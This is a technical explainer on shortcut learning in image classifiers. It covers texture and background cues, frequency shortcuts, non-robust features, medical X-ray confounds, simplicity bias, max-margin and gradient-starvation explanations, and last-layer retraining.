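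Relying on texture is not always a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing away texture hurt accuracy far more in aerial and satellite images than in everyday photographs. The aerial and satellite classes include fields and residential areas, which people also recognise largely by their surface patterns.

### Patterns that people overlook

Some cues, such as the frequencies in an image, are harder to name. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed one frequency at a time from images of a class and recorded how much the loss increased. They then filtered the whole test set to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class.

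The experiment used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and a small network, ResNet-18. With the zebra frequencies alone, the network still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% in the original images. But it also classified 11.8% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2%. With the container-ship frequencies alone, it recognised 54% of the container ships and mistook 18.9% of the other images for them. For several other classes, such as airliners and wagons, it recognised almost none of the images after filtering.

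Wang and colleagues interpret a high rate of both hits and false alarms as evidence of a frequency shortcut, a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough to trigger the class. Some of the false alarms could have a different cause, because filtered images look very unlike photographs and the network has to put them in some class. In a simpler demonstration, the network classified a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence. This is only one picture, but it fits the idea that stripes are enough to trigger the class.

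The researchers also built a test set of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renderings of related classes, with horses in place of zebras. The network's average accuracy on the new classes was 36.7%, but it classified only 2.9% of the horses as "zebra", which counted as the right answer. They see this as a sign that it had not learned the zebra's shape. The test seems harsh, since a network can reasonably use stripes to decide that a horse is not a zebra. The results for tabby cats and fishing vessels, which resemble the Siamese cats and container ships of the training set, are more useful as an example of an out-of-distribution test that leaves a shortcut intact. Several networks did better than average on these classes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to shortcut features that were still present.

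Adversarial examples raise a similar issue at an even finer scale. These are images altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the alterations exploit real regularities in the data, called non-robust features. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f predicts the label if the average of y·f(x) is positive. Such a feature is non-robust if an opponent can make that average zero or negative by changing each image x by a small amount.

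Their evidence comes from a training set with labels that look wrong to a person. The researchers altered each photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then used that class as its label. A picture that plainly shows a dog might then be labeled "cat". In one version of the dataset they chose the new class at random, so nothing a person could see in the picture predicted the label. A new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

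Other researchers question how much this explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example that could coexist: those that use non-robust features, and "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

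Non-robust features are also a borderline case of a shortcut, because they generalise to new photographs and fail only when someone interferes with them. A developer building a security system has reason to remove them, but one who expects no interference may have little.

### Medical images

Shortcuts matter most when people act on a classifier's answers. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues published in 2018. It worked poorly at other hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital where each training X-ray was taken.

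Pooling X-rays from several hospitals can create such a cue and inflate a program's test score. In an invented example, hospital A contributes 1,000 X-rays, 30% of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000 with 1%. A program that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs can rank every X-ray from A as riskier than every X-ray from B. If it breaks ties at random, it will rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 78% of the time in the pooled test, but only 50% of the time within either hospital or at a third one.

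DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of problem in systems that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) cite that work as one of several studies in which traces of how staff acquired or handled the images could reveal the diagnosis. They try to find where such shortcuts lie within chest X-rays, tissue slides and images of skin lesions, as well as in Waterbirds and celebrity portraits.

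For each dataset, Achara and colleagues compared three networks. One was the network under examination. Another learned the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as a demographic one, was roughly balanced. The last learned to predict that attribute itself. The researchers divided each image into a grid and ranked the squares by how much they contributed to each network's answer, which gave three lists of ranks: u for the examined network, w for the balanced one and v for the attribute network. They then calculated

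shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. A high value means that the examined network and the attribute network emphasise similar squares, beyond what the balanced network would lead one to expect.

In both convolutional networks and transformers, the images fell into several groups with different spatial patterns and error rates. An average map for a whole dataset can therefore miss a shortcut that affects only some patients. When Achara and colleagues suppressed the shortcut regions inside a network and amplified the regions tied to the task, performance gaps between groups generally shrank.

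Like worst-group accuracy, the method works only for an attribute that someone already suspects and has recorded. Even when the locations agree, the cues may differ, because the same patch of lung can contain both signs of disease and traces of the scanner.

It can also be hard to tell which medical cues are spurious. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five medical datasets and found that removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on all of them except a set of chest X-rays, which had no colour to remove. Colour can be a sign of disease in skin or stained tissue, but it might also reveal which laboratory prepared a slide. Removing all colour doesn't show which of these signals the networks used.

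### Encoded, used and harmful

The experiments so far support three different claims that people often confuse: that a network encodes a cue, that it uses the cue, and that using it does harm.

A network encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue from its internal numbers. Encoding a cue is common and is weak evidence of how the network reaches its answers. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found information about shape in the middle layers of CNNs, even when shape didn't determine the final answer.

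To show that a network uses a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue and observe a change in the answers. The experimenter can change the image, as Xiao and colleagues did by swapping backgrounds, or intervene inside the network, as Chen and colleagues did with Waterbirds. They started with a simple classifier, built on the output of the caption-trained encoder CLIP, that recognised only 48% of waterbirds on land. They then neutralised the internal concepts that were important for one background but not the other. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. When they instead neutralised the same number of randomly chosen active concepts, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 22%, so the improvement evidently came from reducing the classifier's reliance on the background.

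The harm from relying on spurious patterns depends on the images a network is given. Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the influence of these patterns in one network by removing their positive contributions to the class scores. The network's score on the cue-only photographs improved from 0.630 to 0.763, but its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on images labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which cropping had removed the object, leaving only the surroundings to indicate the label.

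The trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose using a cue raises accuracy by g points on images where it points to the right class, and lowers it by h points on images where it misleads. If q is the share of misleading images, the cue reduces average accuracy when

q > g / (g + h)

If a cue raises accuracy by 2 points on images where it helps and lowers it by 40 points on images where it misleads, relying on it could still improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about 4.8% of images are misleading. But the average counts all errors equally, so it doesn't show which patients are affected. If most of the misleading images come from one hospital or one group of patients, those patients bear most of the loss, even if accuracy improves for everyone else.

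## Why does training favour a shortcut over a better feature?

Training lowers the average loss, so networks tend to learn cues that raise average accuracy. They rely on such cues even when the same images contain a more reliable feature. In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label and the background only usually does, yet the network Sagawa and colleagues trained still depended on the background.

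The bird is the more predictive feature, so predictivity can't explain why training favours the shortcut. The other candidate is availability, or how easily a network can extract and use a feature. Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in photographs, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated artificial data in which they could set each independently.

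### Two features with separate controls

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s, the shortcut feature, and z_c, the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when y = +1 and on −μ when y = −1. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, so its predictivity is the probability that the sign matches the label:

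ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. The two classes overlap less as μ increases. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a μ of about 1.282, and 0.85 requires about 1.036.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions and the multipliers α_s and α_c set the availability. If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut leaves a much stronger trace in the input. It carries no extra information about the label, though, since a classifier can cancel the multiplier by using a smaller weight.

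Multiplying a feature by a constant changes how quickly gradient descent learns to use it. In a model with one weight per feature, doubling a feature's values doubles both the gradient on its weight and the effect of each weight change on the output, so the feature's influence grows four times as fast at first.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut in these data. In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the best weights are in the proportion

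core : shortcut = (1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036) : (1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282) ≈ 0.66 : 0.27

By the same calculation, this classifier is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut should get only a little weight.

To measure how much a trained network relied on it, Hermann and colleagues used 900 test points on an even grid of values of z_s and z_c, which removes the correlation between them. If ŷ is the network's answer, +1 or −1, the measure is

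reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

A network's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if its answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's, so a network that uses the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does has a bias of zero.

### What raised the bias

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

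The bias also depended on the network. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the availability, deeper networks showed a larger bias. Most networks apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Models without such a function barely showed the bias, but a single hidden layer with one was enough to produce it.

In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave both features the same strength but passed the core feature through extra layers of a random network, so that recovering it took more computation. Networks again favoured the more accessible feature.

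### The kernel result

The researchers also derived the trade-off between predictivity and availability mathematically for a network with one very wide hidden layer. Such a network behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples. The network's architecture determines the similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel.

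They calculated how much the predictions change when the availability a of one feature changes, and called this the sensitivity ζ to that feature. In the linear case, rescaling a feature multiplies all the predictions by the same constant, so their pattern stays the same and the two sensitivities are equal. In their approximation of a ReLU network, the pattern can change, and

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = K (a_s² μ_s² − a_c² μ_c²)

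K = 5670 (a_s a_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ / (a_s² μ_s² + a_c² μ_c²)⁹

K is positive whenever both features carry some information. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and class separation, a × μ. For a core feature of predictivity 0.90 and a shortcut of 0.85, the shortcut wins when

a_s / a_c > 1.282 / 1.036 ≈ 1.24

A shortcut that is right five percentage points less often thus needs to be only about a quarter more available.

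That threshold is an illustration rather than a forecast. Hermann and colleagues assumed a very wide network, replaced the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve, and treated the examples of each class as lying very close to the class average. The last assumption fits poorly with values of μ calculated for a standard deviation of 1, because both features would be almost perfectly predictive if the examples were that tightly clustered.

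The formula also predicts the direction of the effect but not a meaningful size. The first eight derivatives of the two sensitivities are identical, and they first differ in the ninth. A small change in availability barely affects that term, since 0.1 to the ninth power is one billionth. The experiments on depth and nonlinearity used availability ratios of 64 and 32, so they support the general trade-off but don't test whether the preference switches near 1.24.

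### Why backgrounds are so available

One way to make a feature in an image more available is to make it bigger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, coloured them according to the two hidden numbers, and trained a ResNet-18 on the images. The circle was the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards it even though it was less predictive.

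The area a feature covers matters partly because a ResNet averages its filters' outputs over all positions before it classifies the image. If grass fills 80% of the positions and a cow fills 20%, and the filters respond equally strongly to both, grass contributes four times as much to the average. The network can also detect green or rippled patches one at a time, whereas recognising an animal usually requires combining several parts.

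The researchers tested this with photographs by making their own versions of Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Celebrity portraits labelled "attractive" or not, with smiling as the other feature, gave a similar result.

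This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with artificial data, because the optimal classifier identifies the bird and the background perfectly. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 images probably recognises birds rather poorly, so its behaviour may be a sensible use of the features it has extracted. Poor recognition could be described as low availability of the bird, but then the network's behaviour is the only evidence for the low availability that is supposed to explain it.

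Changing the background directly gives better evidence. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed up to eight squares of background around it, and turned the background grey. In other versions they blurred the background or added noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird when the two cues conflicted. The effects also appeared in a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer trained on the birds.

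Some of these edits probably reduce predictivity as well as availability, because land and water are harder to tell apart in a grey or noisy picture. The effect of removing squares is easier to interpret, since one remaining patch of forest can still show that the bird is on land.

### Features that are simple to compute

A feature can also be available because a simple function is enough to extract it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that achieves the best possible accuracy using that feature. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first of 50 features separated the two classes. Along each of the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Each feature alone was enough to predict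 the label perfectly.

Networks trained on these data used only the simple feature. When the researchers shuffled its values among the test examples, the networks could no longer distinguish the classes. Shuffling all 49 banded features made no difference. The result was the same with 249 banded features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them after the researchers removed the simple one.

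The networks relied only on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another version, it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the others, now with seven bands, could give 100%. The networks' test accuracy was 94 to 95%, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help. So an easy feature can reduce accuracy even on an in-distribution test, where a shortcut by definition works.

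The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues put a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a way to predict, before training, which feature a network will favour. They gave images to an untrained network with random weights and trained a simple linear classifier to read the colour, shape or texture from the network's activations. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape much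 easier than texture. Sometimes the less favoured feature became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

This defines availability independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Availability depends on how a feature appears in the images, so the order need not contradict the finding that ImageNet networks favour texture over shape. The images here showed isolated shapes with artificial textures, and ImageNet contains neither.

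Hermann and Lampinen also tested features of different difficulty. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first half. The hard feature was a parity rule in the second half. It depended on whether a count was odd or even, so no single entry gave any clue to it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied mainly on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have made the hard rule even harder to learn.

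The evidence for simplicity bias is strongest where researchers have built the features themselves. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because it lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. For photographs, Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious cues tend to be simple. That is plausible for a green background, but it's less obvious that a bird feeder is simpler than a hummingbird. A preference for simple functions can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that even on balanced data, a model may do worse on one group than another merely because that group is more complex for the model.

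### The preference for large margins

Simplicity can't explain every case, because a network may favour one of two features that are equally simple. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. With two classes and an output f(x), this loss depends on the margin m = y · f(x), which is positive when the answer is right:

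ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

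Puli and colleagues show how this can favour a shortcut over a perfect core feature. In their data, the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite value otherwise, but it is multiplied by B = 10. The remaining inputs are random noise. Getting a margin of 1 from the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, while getting it from the shortcut requires a weight of only 0.1, which reduces the squared weight from 1 to 0.01.

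The shortcut gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, but the model can use the noise to correct it. For each exception, the shortcut contributes −1 to the margin, so the noise has to contribute +2. If there are d noise values, each exception has a nearly unique pattern of noise, and weights that match this pattern can supply the +2 with a sum of squares of about 4/d. For k exceptions, the total is roughly

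1/B² + 4k/d

With 10 exceptions and 2,000 noise values, this comes to 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. Chance overlaps between the noise patterns raise the total somewhat, but it stays well below 1. Puli and colleagues prove a more careful version, which also allows for mixtures of the features. They show that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions and both B and the number of inputs are large enough.

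They also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. It classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on a test set in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The theorem requires far more inputs per exception, so it doesn't cover this case. The experiment is therefore separate evidence for the same effect.

### One cause or several?

This result is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have almost no shortcut bias. All 100 inputs in their data come from just two hidden numbers, so there is no independent noise that a model could use to fit the exceptions. Without that noise, relying on a strong but unreliable feature helps a linear model much less.

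The loss functions also differ. Hermann and colleagues used squared error, (y − f(x))², which is lowest when the margin is exactly 1 and rises beyond that. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model in their problem must rely only on the core feature if it gives every example the same margin, as long as there are more examples than input dimensions. In that problem, squared error can reach zero only when the margins are equal, so minimising it should remove the shortcut. Yet the nonlinear networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error still showed a shortcut bias. Their core feature was imperfect, so it could not have produced equal margins by itself, but the result shows that a shortcut bias can arise without a loss that keeps falling as margins grow.

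Simplicity bias seems to conflict with the large-margin explanation more directly. Shah and colleagues observe that a network using all the features would keep its decision boundary further from the examples, and that trained networks give up this larger margin for a simpler boundary. However, they measure the margin as the distance between inputs and the boundary, while the max-margin solution concerns the output relative to the size of the weights. The two are equivalent in a linear model, but in a nonlinear network, a boundary with many pieces may need larger weights. A network with a simple boundary could therefore have a larger output relative to its weights even if that boundary is closer to the examples, though neither paper tests this.

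The explanations may also apply to different stages of training. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes which features a network learns early but doesn't explain why it fails to learn more predictive ones later. A network could come to rely on a strong or simple feature early in training, and the preference for large margins could then maintain that reliance. Gradient starvation, the loss of training signal for one feature because another already fits the examples, could have a similar effect.

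If large margins were the main cause, a loss function that discourages them should solve most of the problem. Puli and colleagues tried four such losses, one of which adds a penalty proportional to f(x)². On their artificial data, a neural network that had done worse than chance with cross-entropy reached 100% accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. The preference for large margins therefore probably contributes to shortcut learning in photographs too, but even with the best of these losses, the network misclassified about a fifth of the worst group.

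## Can more training free a network from a shortcut?

A network that relies on a shortcut early in training could still learn the core feature later. Whether it does depends on how much training signal remains once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly. Raising an example's margin m slightly lowers the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), at the rate

signal = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this signal. At the start of training, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. If a shortcut then raises m to 5, the signal falls to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example now has almost no influence on any weight, including those that could have helped detect an animal's shape.

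### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a class's most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Longer training would fix this if learning were only slower, but Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that a strong feature can also weaken another feature in the final solution.

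A model with two weights shows how. Suppose that in every image the shortcut has the value 3y and the core feature has the value y, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The margin is then

m = 3w_s + w_c

Both weights start at zero. The shortcut's weight grows three times as fast as the core feature's, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so the shortcut always supplies nine-tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut contributes 4.5 and the core feature 0.5. On a new image with the shortcut reversed, the margin is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the network confidently misclassifies the image.

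Longer training makes the mistake worse. When the training margin reaches 10, the margin on the reversed image is −8. Reaching 10 also takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5, because the training signal keeps shrinking.

Developers usually add weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights that stops them growing forever. With a penalty of 0.005(w_s² + w_c²), the core weight in this model settles at 0.52, compared with 3.36 if there were no shortcut.

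Pezeshki and colleagues prove a related result for very wide networks, whose output is almost linear in their weights. They split the network's response to the training set into perpendicular directions, which they call features. Each has a strength s and a final response z*, which measures how far the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

The theorem shows that making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2 when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and they overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof uses several approximations, and its features are mathematical directions that may not match anything a person would name, such as a bird or its background.

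Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, which opened a narrow straight gap between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not bring back the curve, and neither did weight decay, a different optimiser or a different architecture. Penalising large outputs did bring it back, and Puli and colleagues later tried the same kind of penalty on Waterbirds.

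The researchers also tested the penalty on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images and only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. With the penalty, the figures were 70.0% and 68.4%.

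Both networks had learned to use colour, including the one trained with the penalty. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, both were right 9.4% of the time. The network trained with the penalty had also learned shape well enough to follow it when the two cues conflicted.

This is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure, because colour was the more predictive cue in training and even an ideal classifier would have followed it. The researchers also tuned the settings using the test environment. In a more natural test, classifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

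### What exceptions change

In the two-weight model, the shortcut gives the right answer for every image. Pezeshki and colleagues imagine similar data, a book of chess games in which a red arrow always marks the best move. A network can get every move right by finding the arrow, so training doesn't push it to learn chess, as it would if a few of the arrows were misleading.

Suppose the shortcut gives the wrong label for 5 of 100 images, and the network relies on it enough to have a margin of −5 on those images and 5 on the other 95.

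| Images | Number | Margin | Signal from each | Share of total signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is right | 95 | 5 | 0.0067 | 11% |
| Shortcut is wrong | 5 | −5 | 0.993 | 89% |

All 100 images push the core feature's weight up, and their combined push is about eight times what it would be without the exceptions. The exceptions also push the shortcut's weight down. A shortcut that is wrong 5% of the time could not reach a margin of 5 by itself, because the pushes for and against it balance at a margin of ln 19, or about 2.9.

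What happens next depends on how the network can fit the exceptions.

- With no exceptions, the signal fades and nothing pushes the network away from the shortcut.
- With exceptions it cannot memorise, the network can lower their loss only by using the core feature, so it has a strong incentive to learn it.
- With exceptions it can memorise, the network can fit each one by its incidental details. Their margins become positive, and their signal fades too.

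Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds that were all the same size but had different shares of exceptions, meaning images with the opposite background. When half the images in each class were exceptions, the network recognised 84% of waterbirds on land. This fell to 74% when the share was a quarter, 46% when it was 5%, and 22% when there were no exceptions.

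### Exceptions that cannot be memorised

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a case in which memorising is impossible. The input contains only a core feature, which always equals the label, and a shortcut, which equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. With unlimited training, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which ignores the shortcut completely.

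It approaches that solution very slowly, though. The calculation is easiest with the loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. The pushes on the shortcut's weight cancel when

p e^(−(w_c + w_s)) = (1 − p) e^(−(w_c − w_s))

which gives w_s = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.95, this is 1.47. The shortcut's weight stays near that value while the core feature's weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time t. The shortcut's relative influence therefore shrinks as 1/ln t. Halving it means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for a wider class of problems and show that the decline is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

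In this example, the model classifies the exceptions correctly once the core weight exceeds 1.47. The leftover shortcut can still cause errors if the cue is stronger in new images than in training, for instance if the grass is greener.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew, because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs. To isolate it in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new images for the network to separate, so the max-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue, on both handwritten digits and small photographs.

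### Exceptions that a large network memorises

Large networks can fit the exceptions in their training data without learning anything that works on new exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on two datasets. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network and varied the number of combinations. For celebrity portraits, they varied the width of a small ResNet.

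| Data and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Portraits, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The larger models had lower average error than the smaller ones but much higher error on the minority groups. They fitted every minority example in training but failed on new ones, as the original Waterbirds network had.

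Sagawa and colleagues trained all of these models with extra weight on the minority groups. Without it, small models also did badly on the worst group, even though they couldn't memorise the training data. Training can leave a small model with errors on a few rare examples if those errors barely affect the average loss.

Giving rare examples extra weight does little for a model that can memorise them. Giving all four Waterbirds groups equal total weight makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. But the training signal from an example falls almost exponentially as its margin grows, so another 4.1 units of margin (ln 62) cancel the extra weight. Once the model has memorised the rare examples, it can reach that margin just by scaling up its parameters.

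Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of them exceptions to the shortcut. The shortcut was almost noiseless, so a model that used it had to memorise about 300 examples. The core feature was noisy. The sign of the average of its 100 inputs matches the label about 84% of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. The large models used the shortcut. When exceptions were as common as ordinary examples, the shortcut would have left 1,500 to memorise, and large models did better than small ones in the worst group.

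Removing examples works better than reweighting, which fits this explanation. The researchers discarded portraits until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on the remaining portraits had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the portraits.

The counting argument depends on the core feature being noisy, but Nagarajan and colleagues show that a model can prefer the shortcut even when the core inputs determine the label perfectly. They found that separating more images takes larger weights, although they don't explain why. A model that uses only the core inputs needs weights large enough to separate all the images. If the shortcut classifies the majority, the core inputs only have to handle the exceptions, and much smaller weights are enough. In the example from Puli and colleagues,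 the model used noise to classify the exceptions.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into a mistake. More training cannot remove this reliance, because training that continues indefinitely converges to the max-margin solution.

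### The core feature may already be there

A network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Backgrounds that match the label in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
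|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised birds well once the background was no longer misleading, so its problem was how it combined the bird and background cues.

That combination happens partly in the last layer, which multiplies each number from the encoder by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the encoder and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity portraits. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the background and gender no longer helped on the majority.

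Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training designed to protect the worst group produces a better encoder. On Waterbirds, such training reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the specially trained one reached 90.0% and the ordinary one 91.1%. The special training had mainly improved the weighting of features that ordinary training also learned. Training length made little difference to how well a new last layer could recover the core feature.

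However, much of that knowledge came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the encoder on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on more images, the same step raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%. Waterbirds results are therefore weak evidence about whether a network can learn a core feature while a shortcut is available. On satellite images and chest X-rays, which look less like ImageNet, training on the task itself improved the features more.

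Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better test on networks that had no pretraining. As in the images from Shah and colleagues, the shortcut was a simple digit and the core feature was a harder picture below it. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, the networks scored zero in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the core feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck. So when a shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, a network can learn the core feature poorly if that feature is hard enough compared with the shortcut.

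Retraining the last layer also did little to reduce ImageNet networks' preference for texture. It raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% reached by training the whole network on repainted images.

### What retraining leaves behind

Le and colleagues examined what last-layer retraining changes inside a network. They gave each neuron a score for how much of the image region it responds to lies on the spurious cue:

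score = average of (area of the neuron's region on the cue / area of the neuron's region)

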